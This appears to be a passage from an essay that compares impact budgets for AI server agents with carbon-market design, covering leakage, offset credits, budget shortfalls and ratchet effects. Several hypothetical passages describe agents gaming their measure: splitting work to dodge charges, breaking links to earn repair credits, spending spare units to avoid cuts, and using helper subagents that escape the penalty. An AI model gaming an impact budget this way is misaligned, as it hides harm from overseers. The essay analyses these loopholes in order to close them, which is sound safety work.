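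Under current law the free allowances for these industries end in 2034. EUROMETAL's *Proposed CBAM factor relaxation maintains import risk* compares that schedule with the Commission's July 2026 proposal:

| Year | Free allocation left, current law | Free allocation left, proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 2028 | 90% | 91.5% |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 59% |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| 2034 to 2037 | 0% | 15% |
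| 2038 | 0% | 0% |

The Commission argues that some risk of leakage remains. The charge doesn't help EU firms compete in foreign markets, for example. In *EU ETS amendments*, a position paper summary from the campaign group Sandbag, Neder (2026) replies that the charge already protects manufacturers at home and makes extra free allowances at least partly redundant. EU steel prices rose by €9 to €13 a tonne in January 2026, which Neder says was well above the rise in steelmakers' net carbon costs.

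Manufacturers can also avoid a charge on raw materials by moving later stages of production abroad. If the EU charges for imported steel but not for imported steel parts, they can make the parts abroad and import those instead. On 1 December 2026, EU legislators provisionally agreed that from 2028 the charge would also cover 417 products containing a lot of steel or aluminium. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists the criteria: carbon must account for at least 5% of a product's cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and production must emit at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The change would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the agreement allows temporary exemptions in serious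 and unforeseen circumstances. The Parliament and the Council still have to formally adopt the agreement.

Importers can't buy certificates until February 2027 and have until 30 September 2027 to hand in the first ones, so it is too early to say how much leakage the charge prevents.

### How harm leaves an agent's account

Agents have counterparts to most of these channels, and some of their own.

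| Channel | Example for the server agents | Similar case in climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside services and people | A team hires a data-cleaning service, which deletes the invoices | Production moves abroad |
| Agents without a budget | A user gives a refused task to another agent | Customers buy foreign steel |
| Freed capacity | The agents leave a maintenance slot unused, and another department fills it with restarts | Cheaper fuel encourages others to burn more |
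| Small actions | The account ignores charges below 1 unit, so agents split their work into small steps | Production shifts to firms too small for the scheme |
| Later harm | A backup fails silently in November, and nobody notices until March | A protected forest burns down after the credits are sold |
| Kinds of harm the measure omits | To avoid outages, agents ask staff to confirm every step, which takes up their day | A power station switches to gas, and the scheme ignores methane leaking from pipelines |

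An agent can pass work to a person without causing leakage. A colleague who knows which invoices the accountant needs may do the job without harming anyone. The company should therefore count any harm that results, but not the handover itself. If handovers used up units, agents would have a reason to attempt work they should leave to someone else.

Refused tasks are harder to account for, because the value of a refusal depends on how easily the user can find a replacement. Suppose an agent refuses a request that would cause 10 units of harm, and the user gives it to an agent with no budget, which causes 15. The first agent's account shows a saving of 10 units, although the refusal led to 5 more units of harm than accepting would have. If nobody else had been willing to do the task, the refusal would have prevented all 10.

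A tighter budget can increase harm that the measure omits. Asking staff to confirm each step may be sensible when an agent is about to delete a database. But if confirmations use no units and each outage uses 3, an agent short of units will ask them to confirm everything. The company might then have fewer outages but more staff overtime.

An operator might estimate the leakage rate by limiting a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing them with the rest. But this comparison overstates the budget's benefit if the limited teams pass work to the others. Suppose each group would normally cause 140 units of harm. The limited group cuts its own harm to 100, but the work it passes on raises the other group's to 152. The groups then differ by 52 units, although total harm has fallen by only 28.

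The operator could avoid this by limiting all the teams in some randomly chosen months and none in others, with gaps long enough for postponed work to show up. It should then compare totals that don't depend on who caused the harm, such as all customer complaints or all requests to restore a file. If the agents' charges fall by 40 units and complaints fall by much less than expected from that drop, some of the harm has probably moved.

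### What a helper can do

Some impact measures can miss harm even if the account covers every agent in the company. Attainable utility preservation, for example, scores an action by how much it changes what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that such a measure can miss what a helper created by the agent can do.

In Armstrong's example, an agent moves around a small grid with a red button, and the penalty depends on how quickly the agent could get the button pressed. Walking up to the button therefore raises the penalty. If a helper walks up to it instead, the helper's abilities grow, but the penalty stays the same because it measures only the agent's abilities, which have not changed.

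The gap closes when the agent fully controls the helper. An agent that could order the helper to press the button can get it pressed sooner, so the helper's position counts towards the agent's score. The problem is therefore worst with helpers that act independently. Naiff and Goel add that the problem affects measures meant to stop an agent from gaining abilities, while those meant to stop it from losing abilities still work.

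Adding each helper's abilities to the score would require a definition of a helper. Armstrong compares a helper that follows a fixed program to a boulder that the agent has set rolling. The boulder also carries out the agent's plan, but it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have done instead. A script that the server agent schedules for next week raises the same difficulty.

An account can avoid much of this by counting effects instead of abilities. Deleting an invoice uses the same number of units whether the agent, a subagent or a script does it, as long as the company can trace the deletion to the job that led to it. But a helper with wide access uses no units until it acts, so the company still needs permissions, and limits passed from parent to subagent, to control what helpers could do. Armstrong's argument rests on small worked examples and mathematics, and doesn't show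 how often real agents would run into this gap.

### Offset credits

Leakage is harm that moves outside the account. Offset credits allow more harm inside the account in return for an improvement outside it. A power company might pay to protect a forest and then emit one extra tonne of carbon dioxide for each tonne the forest is supposed to save. If the saving isn't real, total emissions rise.

The best-known failure involves HFC-23, a powerful warming gas that factories produce as waste when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol's credit rules, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 cost very little but counted as preventing 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Michael Wara calculated in *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007) that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. They therefore had a reason to produce more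 of the waste gas to be paid for destroying it.

Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, studied plants that earned credits for destroying the industrial gases HFC-23 or SF6. All of the plants increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once doing so could earn them more credits. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013.

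Other credits have failed for more ordinary reasons. Probst, Toetzke and Kontoleon (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, worked with several colleagues to compare the credits that projects received with the cuts that researchers could confirm. Their analysis covers almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued. Less than 16% represented real cuts, with large differences between types of project:

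| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6 | 16% |
| Supplying cleaner cookstoves | 11% |
| Building wind farms | no significant cut found |
| Improving forest management | no significant cut found |

HFC-23 projects did best despite the bad incentive, presumably because a factory can measure how much gas it burns and has little other reason to burn it. Credits for a wind farm that would have been profitable without them prevent no emissions. *Carbon credit markets*, from 10 New Insights in Climate Science, also blames project developers for choosing favourable data and unrealistic assumptions. It reports similar problems with credits for planting trees and storing carbon in soil.

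### Should agents earn allowance for repairs?

Suppose the server company lets its agents earn units by repairing broken links and recovering lost files. The agents have a budget of 100 units and earn another 25 for repairs. If 16% of those credits reflect real repairs, the agents have undone 4 units of harm and can cause 25 more. If they use their full allowance, net harm rises from 100 units to 121.

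An agent might also break things in order to repair them, much as the factories produced gas in order to destroy it. Suppose breaking a link has a charge of 3 units, and the company traces 60% of broken links to the agent that broke them. On average, breaking a link then uses 1.8 units. If repairing one earns 2 units, an agent gains by doing both. The credit is safe only if

credit for a repair < chance of tracing the damage × charge for causing it

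When the company can rarely trace a type of damage, the largest credit it can safely offer is close to zero. This resembles the earlier problem of an agent that undoes its own work to lower its score, except that the company would be offering the reward deliberately, while the baseline creates that incentive by accident.

The company would also have to estimate how many of the repairs would have happened anyway. It could take a random sample of the links that agents have chosen to repair and leave those links alone. If staff repair 60% of the sample within the month, an agent that repairs 20 similar links should get credit for only 8. A sample of all broken links would make the agents' contribution look too large, because agents looking for easy credits will pick the simplest cases, which staff would probably have repaired soon.

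A repair also has to last. If a tenth of the repaired links break again within three months, the credit for those 20 repairs should fall from 8 links to 7.2. The company could withhold part of each credit until it has checked that the repair has lasted. Similarly, the European Commission wants to withhold 20% of free allowances from 2031 until firms show that they have cut emissions, according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026).

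Even a genuine repair may not make up for new harm. Fixing twenty links doesn't bring back the accountant's only copy of an invoice, and the people who benefit from the repairs may not be those who lose their files.

For most companies it would be simpler to treat repairs as ordinary tasks that earn no allowance. If an agent quickly undoes its own mistake, the company could refund part of the original charge, minus any harm done in the meantime. If the company wants credits, it should decide in advance what happens when they prove unreliable. The EU's July 2026 proposal, which would allow purchases of up to 260 million tonnes' worth of international credits between 2036 and 2040, includes such a rule. If good credits are unavailable or too expensive, the cap would fall by 2.7% a year from 2036 instead of 1.7%.

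### Closing the gaps

The most direct remedy for leakage is to count effects more widely. If the server company counts the effects of every department's agents, and of staff who act at an agent's request, passing work around the company no longer saves any units. In the climate models, leakage likewise fell as schemes covered more of the world's emissions. But wider counting needs more monitoring, and a company usually can't see inside its suppliers' systems.

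For outside services, the company could copy the EU's carbon charge on imports. When a team buys a service, the company would deduct the harm the service is likely to cause from the team's impact budget. Suppliers with reliable records could use their own figures, and the company would apply a default figure to other suppliers.

The default charge for services that don't supply records should be higher than the average. Suppose half of all data-cleaning services cause 4 units of harm per job and the other half cause 8. If the default is 6, the careful services will supply their records and the careless ones won't, so the charge for a job that causes 8 units will be only 6. The EU has the same problem with importers and is adding 10% to most of its default values for 2026, 20% for 2027 and 30% from 2028. Adding 30% in the example would raise the default to 7.8, close to the 8 units caused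 by the services that still use it.

Other details of the EU's scheme also apply to impact budgets. Its exemption for small importers depends on how much they import in a year, not on the size of each shipment, so they can't qualify by splitting shipments. A company that wanted to exempt minor purchases should similarly apply the limit to a team's monthly total. It should also charge for finished services that include risky work. Otherwise a team that would be charged units for using an outside deletion service could avoid the charge by buying a complete file migration that includes the deletions. If a supplier has already been charged for the same harm under another budget, the company should deduct that charge, as the EU plans to do for carbon prices paid abroad.

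Liability for harm that appears late has to last beyond the window. Suppose that every 30 days, people discover half of the lost files not yet reported. An account that closed 30 days after each job would count half of the losses, and one that stayed open for 90 days would count 87.5%. When a job starts, the company could set aside units for the losses it expects to be reported later, then release them or deduct more as reports come in. Like a debt of borrowed units, this liability has to outlast the agent, so it should belong to the team or to a shared account.

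Longer liability, like a baseline that reaches far back, can give an agent a reason to reverse old work. The company can reduce this risk by charging for late harm without giving credit for reversals. Problems will still become harder to trace to a particular job as time passes.

| Type of leakage | Wider account | Charges for bought-in services | Liability beyond the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work passed to another department | prevents it | no effect | no effect |
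| Work bought from outside | helps only if the supplier shares its records | reduces it | catches late harm, if the company can trace it |
| Harm that appears after the month ends | no effect | no effect | reduces it |
| Kinds of harm the measure omits | helps only if the company adds a charge for them | no effect | no effect |
| Refused tasks that another company's agent does | no effect | no effect | no effect |

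None of these remedies affects the leakage in the last row, because the company neither runs nor pays the agent that does the refused task. Preventing that kind of leakage would take common limits among the companies that provide agents, just as carbon leakage falls when more countries join a scheme. Until such limits exist, an operator can at least estimate how much harm its refusals prevent. If seven in ten refused users get the same work done elsewhere with the same harm, refusals that lower the operator's recorded harm by 10 units lower total harm by only 3.

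## What happens when the budget runs out

Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a customer database to a new server when its impact budget runs out. Some orders are on the old server and some on the new one, so customers can see only some of their purchases. If the agent stops at once, as a strict budget seems to require, the harm continues. A budget that counts only the effects of actions would leave out this harm, because it would treat stopping as having no impact.

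### Keeping enough to stop safely

To avoid getting stuck, the agent has to look further ahead than the next charge. Call a point in the job a safe stop if the agent can leave things there without causing further harm. Let *b* be the budget left, *c* the charge for the next step, and *F* the lowest total charge for getting from there to a safe stop, either by finishing the job or by undoing it. The agent should begin the step only if

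*b* − *c* ≥ *F*

in every outcome the step might have.

If this condition fails for some outcome, the agent could reach a state where every route to a safe stop would exceed the budget. If it holds, the remaining budget covers the route with the least impact. Each step on that route uses only its share of *F*, so the balance always covers the remaining steps. Brahmanage and Kumar use a similar test to keep agents out of states they can't recover from, but when outcomes are uncertain, their guarantee holds only on average.

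In the database move, suppose the agent has copied the data and is about to switch customers to the new server, a step that uses 6 units of its budget. It must then either match up the two sets of orders or switch customers back. It learns only after the switch whether the records are tidy or messy, which are equally likely.

| Charge after the switch | Tidy records | Messy records |
|---|---|---|
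| Finish the move | 5 | 9 |
| Switch customers back | 7 | 7 |
| Cheapest way to a safe stop (*F*) | 5 | 7 |

The agent therefore needs 6 + 7 = 13 units before it switches. With 12, it would have 6 left, the average of 5 and 7, but half the time that would be one unit too few to stop safely. With 13 or 14 it may go ahead, but if the records are messy it will have to switch back, using 13 units in total for nothing. The rule keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it still has to judge whether the attempt is worthwhile. With 15 units it can finish either way.

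If several agents share an account, each has to reserve the full 13 units before switching. Ten agents switching at once would need 130 units, more than the month's budget, so they would have to take turns.

These reserves need special protection. In the design by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, the accounting program cancels old reservations as the budget runs low, and in extreme cases blocks all outside effects. That makes sense for abandoned plans, but it could leave an agent stuck in the middle of a move. A reserve for safe completion should last until the job reaches a safe stop. The company should also calculate the reserve's size, because an attacker could make large reservations to stop other agents from working.

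### Four ways to respond

Once the agents have stopped safely, the company can make them wait until the next month. It can also let them overdraw and repay the excess plus a fine, sell them extra units at a high fixed price, or ask a person to approve more.

Suppose a fault makes each extra unit worth 6 more than usual to both task A and task B for one month. With a budget of 100 units, this raises the shadow price from 3 to 9. The table also shows a worse fault, which makes each extra unit worth 16 more. The next month is normal and has a budget of 100 units.

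| Response | Milder fault: use this month, then next | Worse fault: use this month, then next |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | 100, then 100 | 100, then 100 |
| Fine of 4 per unit, plus repayment next month | 120, then 80 | 200, then 0 |
| Extra units for sale at 8 each | 120, then 100 | 320, then 100 |
| A person approves up to 10 extra units | 110, then 100 | 110, then 100 |

In the milder case, the agents use 20 extra units under either the fine or the fixed price, which adds 170 in task value. Repaying the units loses 70 in task value the next month but leaves total impact over the two months unchanged. Selling the units avoids that loss but adds 20 units of impact. If each unit does harm worth 5, repayment leaves the company 100 better off than a hard stop, and selling leaves it 70 better off. Repayment is the better choice here only if the agents do repay and harm depends on total impact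 rather than its timing.

Under the worse fault, the fine lets agents use all of next month's budget, and the fixed price lets total use more than triple. A limit on approvals prevents both, but it also rejects work worth more than 18 per unit. A person can judge a case that no formula anticipated but may take hours to answer, so the agent should stop at a safe point before asking.

### Fines and price ceilings in carbon markets

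The European Union fines firms that hand in too few emissions allowances and also requires them to make up the shortfall. Firms must hand in allowances for each year's emissions by 30 September of the following year. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, a firm that falls short pays €100 for each missing tonne, an amount that rises with inflation, and its name is published. Under *Article 16 Penalties* of the EU's emissions trading law, a firm that pays the fine must still hand in the missing allowances.

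If an allowance costs €75 this year and next, a firm that falls short pays €175 per tonne instead of €75. Without the duty to make up the shortfall, €100 would in effect be the maximum price, and firms could exceed the cap whenever allowances cost more. Because firms do have to cover the shortfall later, falling short saves money only if this year's price is higher than next year's price plus the €100 fine, as when allowances cost €250 now and €80 next year. Even then, a firm's extra emissions reduce the allowances left for later.

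California instead offers extra allowances at fixed prices. The California Air Resources Board's *Reserve Sale Notice* (2026) lists 66.8 million reserve allowances at $65.31 each and 89.5 million at $83.92. If the price reached a ceiling of about $103, the state would sell firms as many more units as they needed to cover their emissions. The Independent Emissions Market Advisory Committee (2026), which advises the state, points out that the programme would then work like a carbon tax, with no limit on emissions.

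California has never needed these measures. Allowances sold for $32.48 in August 2026, less than a third of the ceiling, as Jones (2026) reported in *California’s latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage*. The California Air Resources Board's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response* notes that the state had never held a reserve sale.

Until 2025, the law required the state to use the money from sales at the ceiling price to cut at least one ton of emissions elsewhere for every extra ton. A new law dropped this requirement and allows other uses, such as rebates on household energy costs. The committee suggests the state could still pay for electric vehicles or heat pumps and count the emissions they avoid. But it would have to exclude purchases people would have made anyway, and the cuts might cost more per ton than the ceiling price. If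 avoiding a ton cost $206, for example, the money from two extra tons would offset only one of them.

A company that sells its agents extra units has the same problem. To keep total harm from rising, it must charge at least the cost of preventing or repairing an equal amount of harm, and spend the money on doing so. It should also limit how many units it sells, as California does at the two lower prices.

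### When Los Angeles ran short of permits

The RECLAIM market did run short of credits. From 1994, it capped emissions of smog-forming nitrogen oxides from more than 350 plants in the Los Angeles area, and each credit was valid for a single year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) interviewed plant operators, brokers, environmental groups and regulators for *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District’s Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002). It found that early allocations were 40% to 60% above actual emissions. Models had predicted that credits would cost $11,257 a ton by 1999, but credits for that year sold for an average of $1,827. Many power producers cancelled orders for pollution controls and bought credits instead.

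The cap fell every year, and the regulator warned that emissions would reach it in 1998 or 1999. In 2000, demand for electricity rose in California's newly deregulated market while a drought reduced the supply of hydropower. Old power stations around Los Angeles ran far more than expected. New pollution controls take 18 to 36 months to install, so the stations' owners bought credits, and they had little reason to resist high prices because they could pass the cost on to customers. The local regulator's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (South Coast AQMD, 2001) shows that power producers had about 14% of that year's allocations but bought 67% of the credits sold with a December 2000 expiry date.

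| When the trade took place | Type of credit | Price per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Valid for 2000 | $4,284 on average |
| 2000 | Valid for 2000 | more than $45,000 on average |
| February 2001 | Record price | $124,000 |
| Early 2003 | Valid for 2002 | less than $2,000 on average |

RECLAIM's rules required a review once the average price passed $15,000 a ton, but didn't specify what the regulator should do next. The regulator formed a committee in October 2000 and considered options ranging from an emergency price cap to no change. In May 2001 it removed power stations from the market, ordered them to install pollution controls and charged them $15,000 for each ton above their allocation.

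Prices then fell. South Coast AQMD's *Progress Report on Installation of NOx Control Equipment at RECLAIM Facilities* (2003) attributes this to the new rules, and counts 107 applications to install controls between January 2001 and June 2003. But some people EPA interviewed believed that high prices would have led plants to install controls anyway, and that the sudden rule change made planning harder. The regulator had noted in January 2001 that plants were already applying to install controls. Fowlie, Holland and Mansur note that verdicts on RECLAIM range from clear success to "spectacular" failure.

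Agent operators can learn at least as much from the cheap years as from the crisis. When a budget has plenty to spare, there is little reason to build safer tools, such as a recycle bin for deleted files. If the budget suddenly becomes tight, those tools may take too long to build. Operators should also decide beforehand how to respond to a shortage, because the Los Angeles regulator took seven months to go from a committee to new rules, while agents can use up a month's budget in minutes.

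### Error budgets at Google

Software companies already use a budget for harm and decide in advance what to do when it runs out. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), by Google's engineers, describes this "error budget". A service with a target of 99.9% availability may fail for 0.1% of the time, or 43.2 minutes in 30 days. Developers may release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once failures have used it up, releases stop and the developers work on reliability.

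The service keeps running while releases are stopped. Google traces roughly 70% of its outages to changes in live systems, so stopping releases helps. A sample policy in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) still permits security fixes and urgent repairs. Agents that have used up their budget could similarly read logs, use their reserves to finish or undo current jobs, and carry out approved repairs, but start nothing new that would use more of the budget.

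If the budget is measured over the latest 30 days, a single 50-minute outage exceeds it, and a complete halt would stop releases until the outage is a month old. The 2016 book recommends gentler versions, in which teams slow releases as the budget runs low.

Google reports that many of its products use error budgets, and that developers themselves ask for more testing because they don't want a bad release to delay the next one. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't compare these teams with similar ones without such a rule. An error budget counts failures only after they happen. That works for outages, which staff can end, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't get it back by stopping.

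### When the limit always gives way

The 2016 book also says that a team struggling to release new features may choose a looser target. This makes sense if the original target was too strict, but if a team can loosen its target whenever it gets in the way, the target no longer limits anything.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this kind of limit a soft budget constraint. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), he described state-owned firms in socialist economies that could keep making losses because the state would cover them. Their managers expected a rescue, so they had little reason to control costs.

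Even a sensible funder may agree to a request for more, as Dewatripont and Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). Suppose a job is worth 100 to the company and needs 30 units, each of which does 5 in harm. The total harm would be 150, so the company should refuse the job. But the team asks for only 15 units, uses them, and then asks for 15 more. The harm from the first 15 has already happened. Another 15 would do 75 in harm and complete work worth 100, so the company gains 25 by agreeing, although the job as a whole loses 50. A team that expects this has a reason to understate what it needs. If it knew that the company would refuse, it would gain nothing by starting.

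The reserve for safe completion makes it easier to refuse extra units, because the agents can always back out without leaving a database half-moved. The company can also limit the number of approvals. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler warn against an "unlimited human escape hatch". Whoever approves extra units should answer for the harm, not for the job's success. The company should also count those units in its totals. If it has a monthly budget of 100 units and approves 5 more ten times a month, its real budget is 150.

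### Why careful use should not shrink the budget

An operator can also make the opposite mistake of cutting the budget whenever agents don't use all of it. Soviet planners similarly raised the targets of factories that had exceeded them, so managers learned to hold back production. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose tasks A and B need only 80 units in a quiet month, and using the other 20 would add only 0.5 in value per unit, or 10 in total. If the team leaves those 20 unused and the company therefore cuts all later budgets to 80, the tasks bring 520 instead of 590 in every normal month. The team can avoid that monthly loss of 70 by using the spare units now, even if doing so causes harm worth 100. An agent trained to maximise value over many months might learn to do this.

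Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) shows how strongly such a rule weakens a reward for good performance. Applied to agents, suppose the company pays a team for each unit it leaves unused and then lowers the budget by a fraction λ of the unused amount. If the team discounts the future at a rate *r* per month, the reward is really worth

reward × *r*/(*r* + λ)

With a reward of 3, a discount rate of 1% and a λ of 10%, saving a unit is worth only 0.27 to the team.

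*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers held back their output when employers could respond to high output by demanding more. Competition in the labour market almost eliminated this behaviour. Teams inside one company usually can't take their work to another budget, so they are more like the workers without competition.

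To avoid the ratchet effect, the company could fix the budget for six months at a time and base changes on new evidence about harm or on better tools, instead of on recent use alone. The EU's Market Stability Reserve has a milder form of the same problem, because it reduces the supply of new allowances when firms save many of their existing ones.

### Exceeding the limit and repairing the harm later

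Little of the carbon budget for 1.5 °C is left, so many climate scenarios assume that the world will exceed the limit and later remove carbon dioxide from the air. This resembles borrowing, except that the borrower makes up the debt by undoing past harm as well as by causing less new harm.

Each thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the climate by about 0.45 °C, so reversing 0.1 °C of warming means removing roughly 220 billion tonnes. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Smith, Geden and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. At that rate, reversing 0.1 °C would take about a century even if all emissions had stopped, and it wouldn't bring back extinct species. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner and colleagues, 2024) warns that the climate may warm more than expected, in which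 case the world could need to remove several hundred billion tonnes more, which may not be feasible.

Some harm from agents is easier to reverse than warming, and some is impossible to reverse.

| Harm beyond the budget | Can the company reverse it later? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Broken links and wrong settings | usually | the time people lost in the meantime |
| Deleted files that have a backup | yes, if the backup works | any work people did without them |
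| Customers' lost trust | slowly and in part | the customers who have already left |
| An outage | no, it can only end it | all the harm done during the outage |
| A leaked customer list | no | the leak |

Even in the easiest case, the delay matters. Suppose the company allows 40 broken links at any one time, but the agents break 60 to meet a deadline and repair the extra 20 after 15 working days. If each broken link wastes ten minutes of staff time a day, those 20 links waste 50 hours, which the repairs don't recover.

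A company should therefore plan to exceed the budget only if it knows how to repair the resulting harm and the harm done in the meantime is acceptable. It should also set aside the staff time and any budget units needed for repairs before the agents exceed the budget. Climate plans that rely on removing carbon dioxide later have no comparable reserve, because most of the removal capacity they need does not yet exist.
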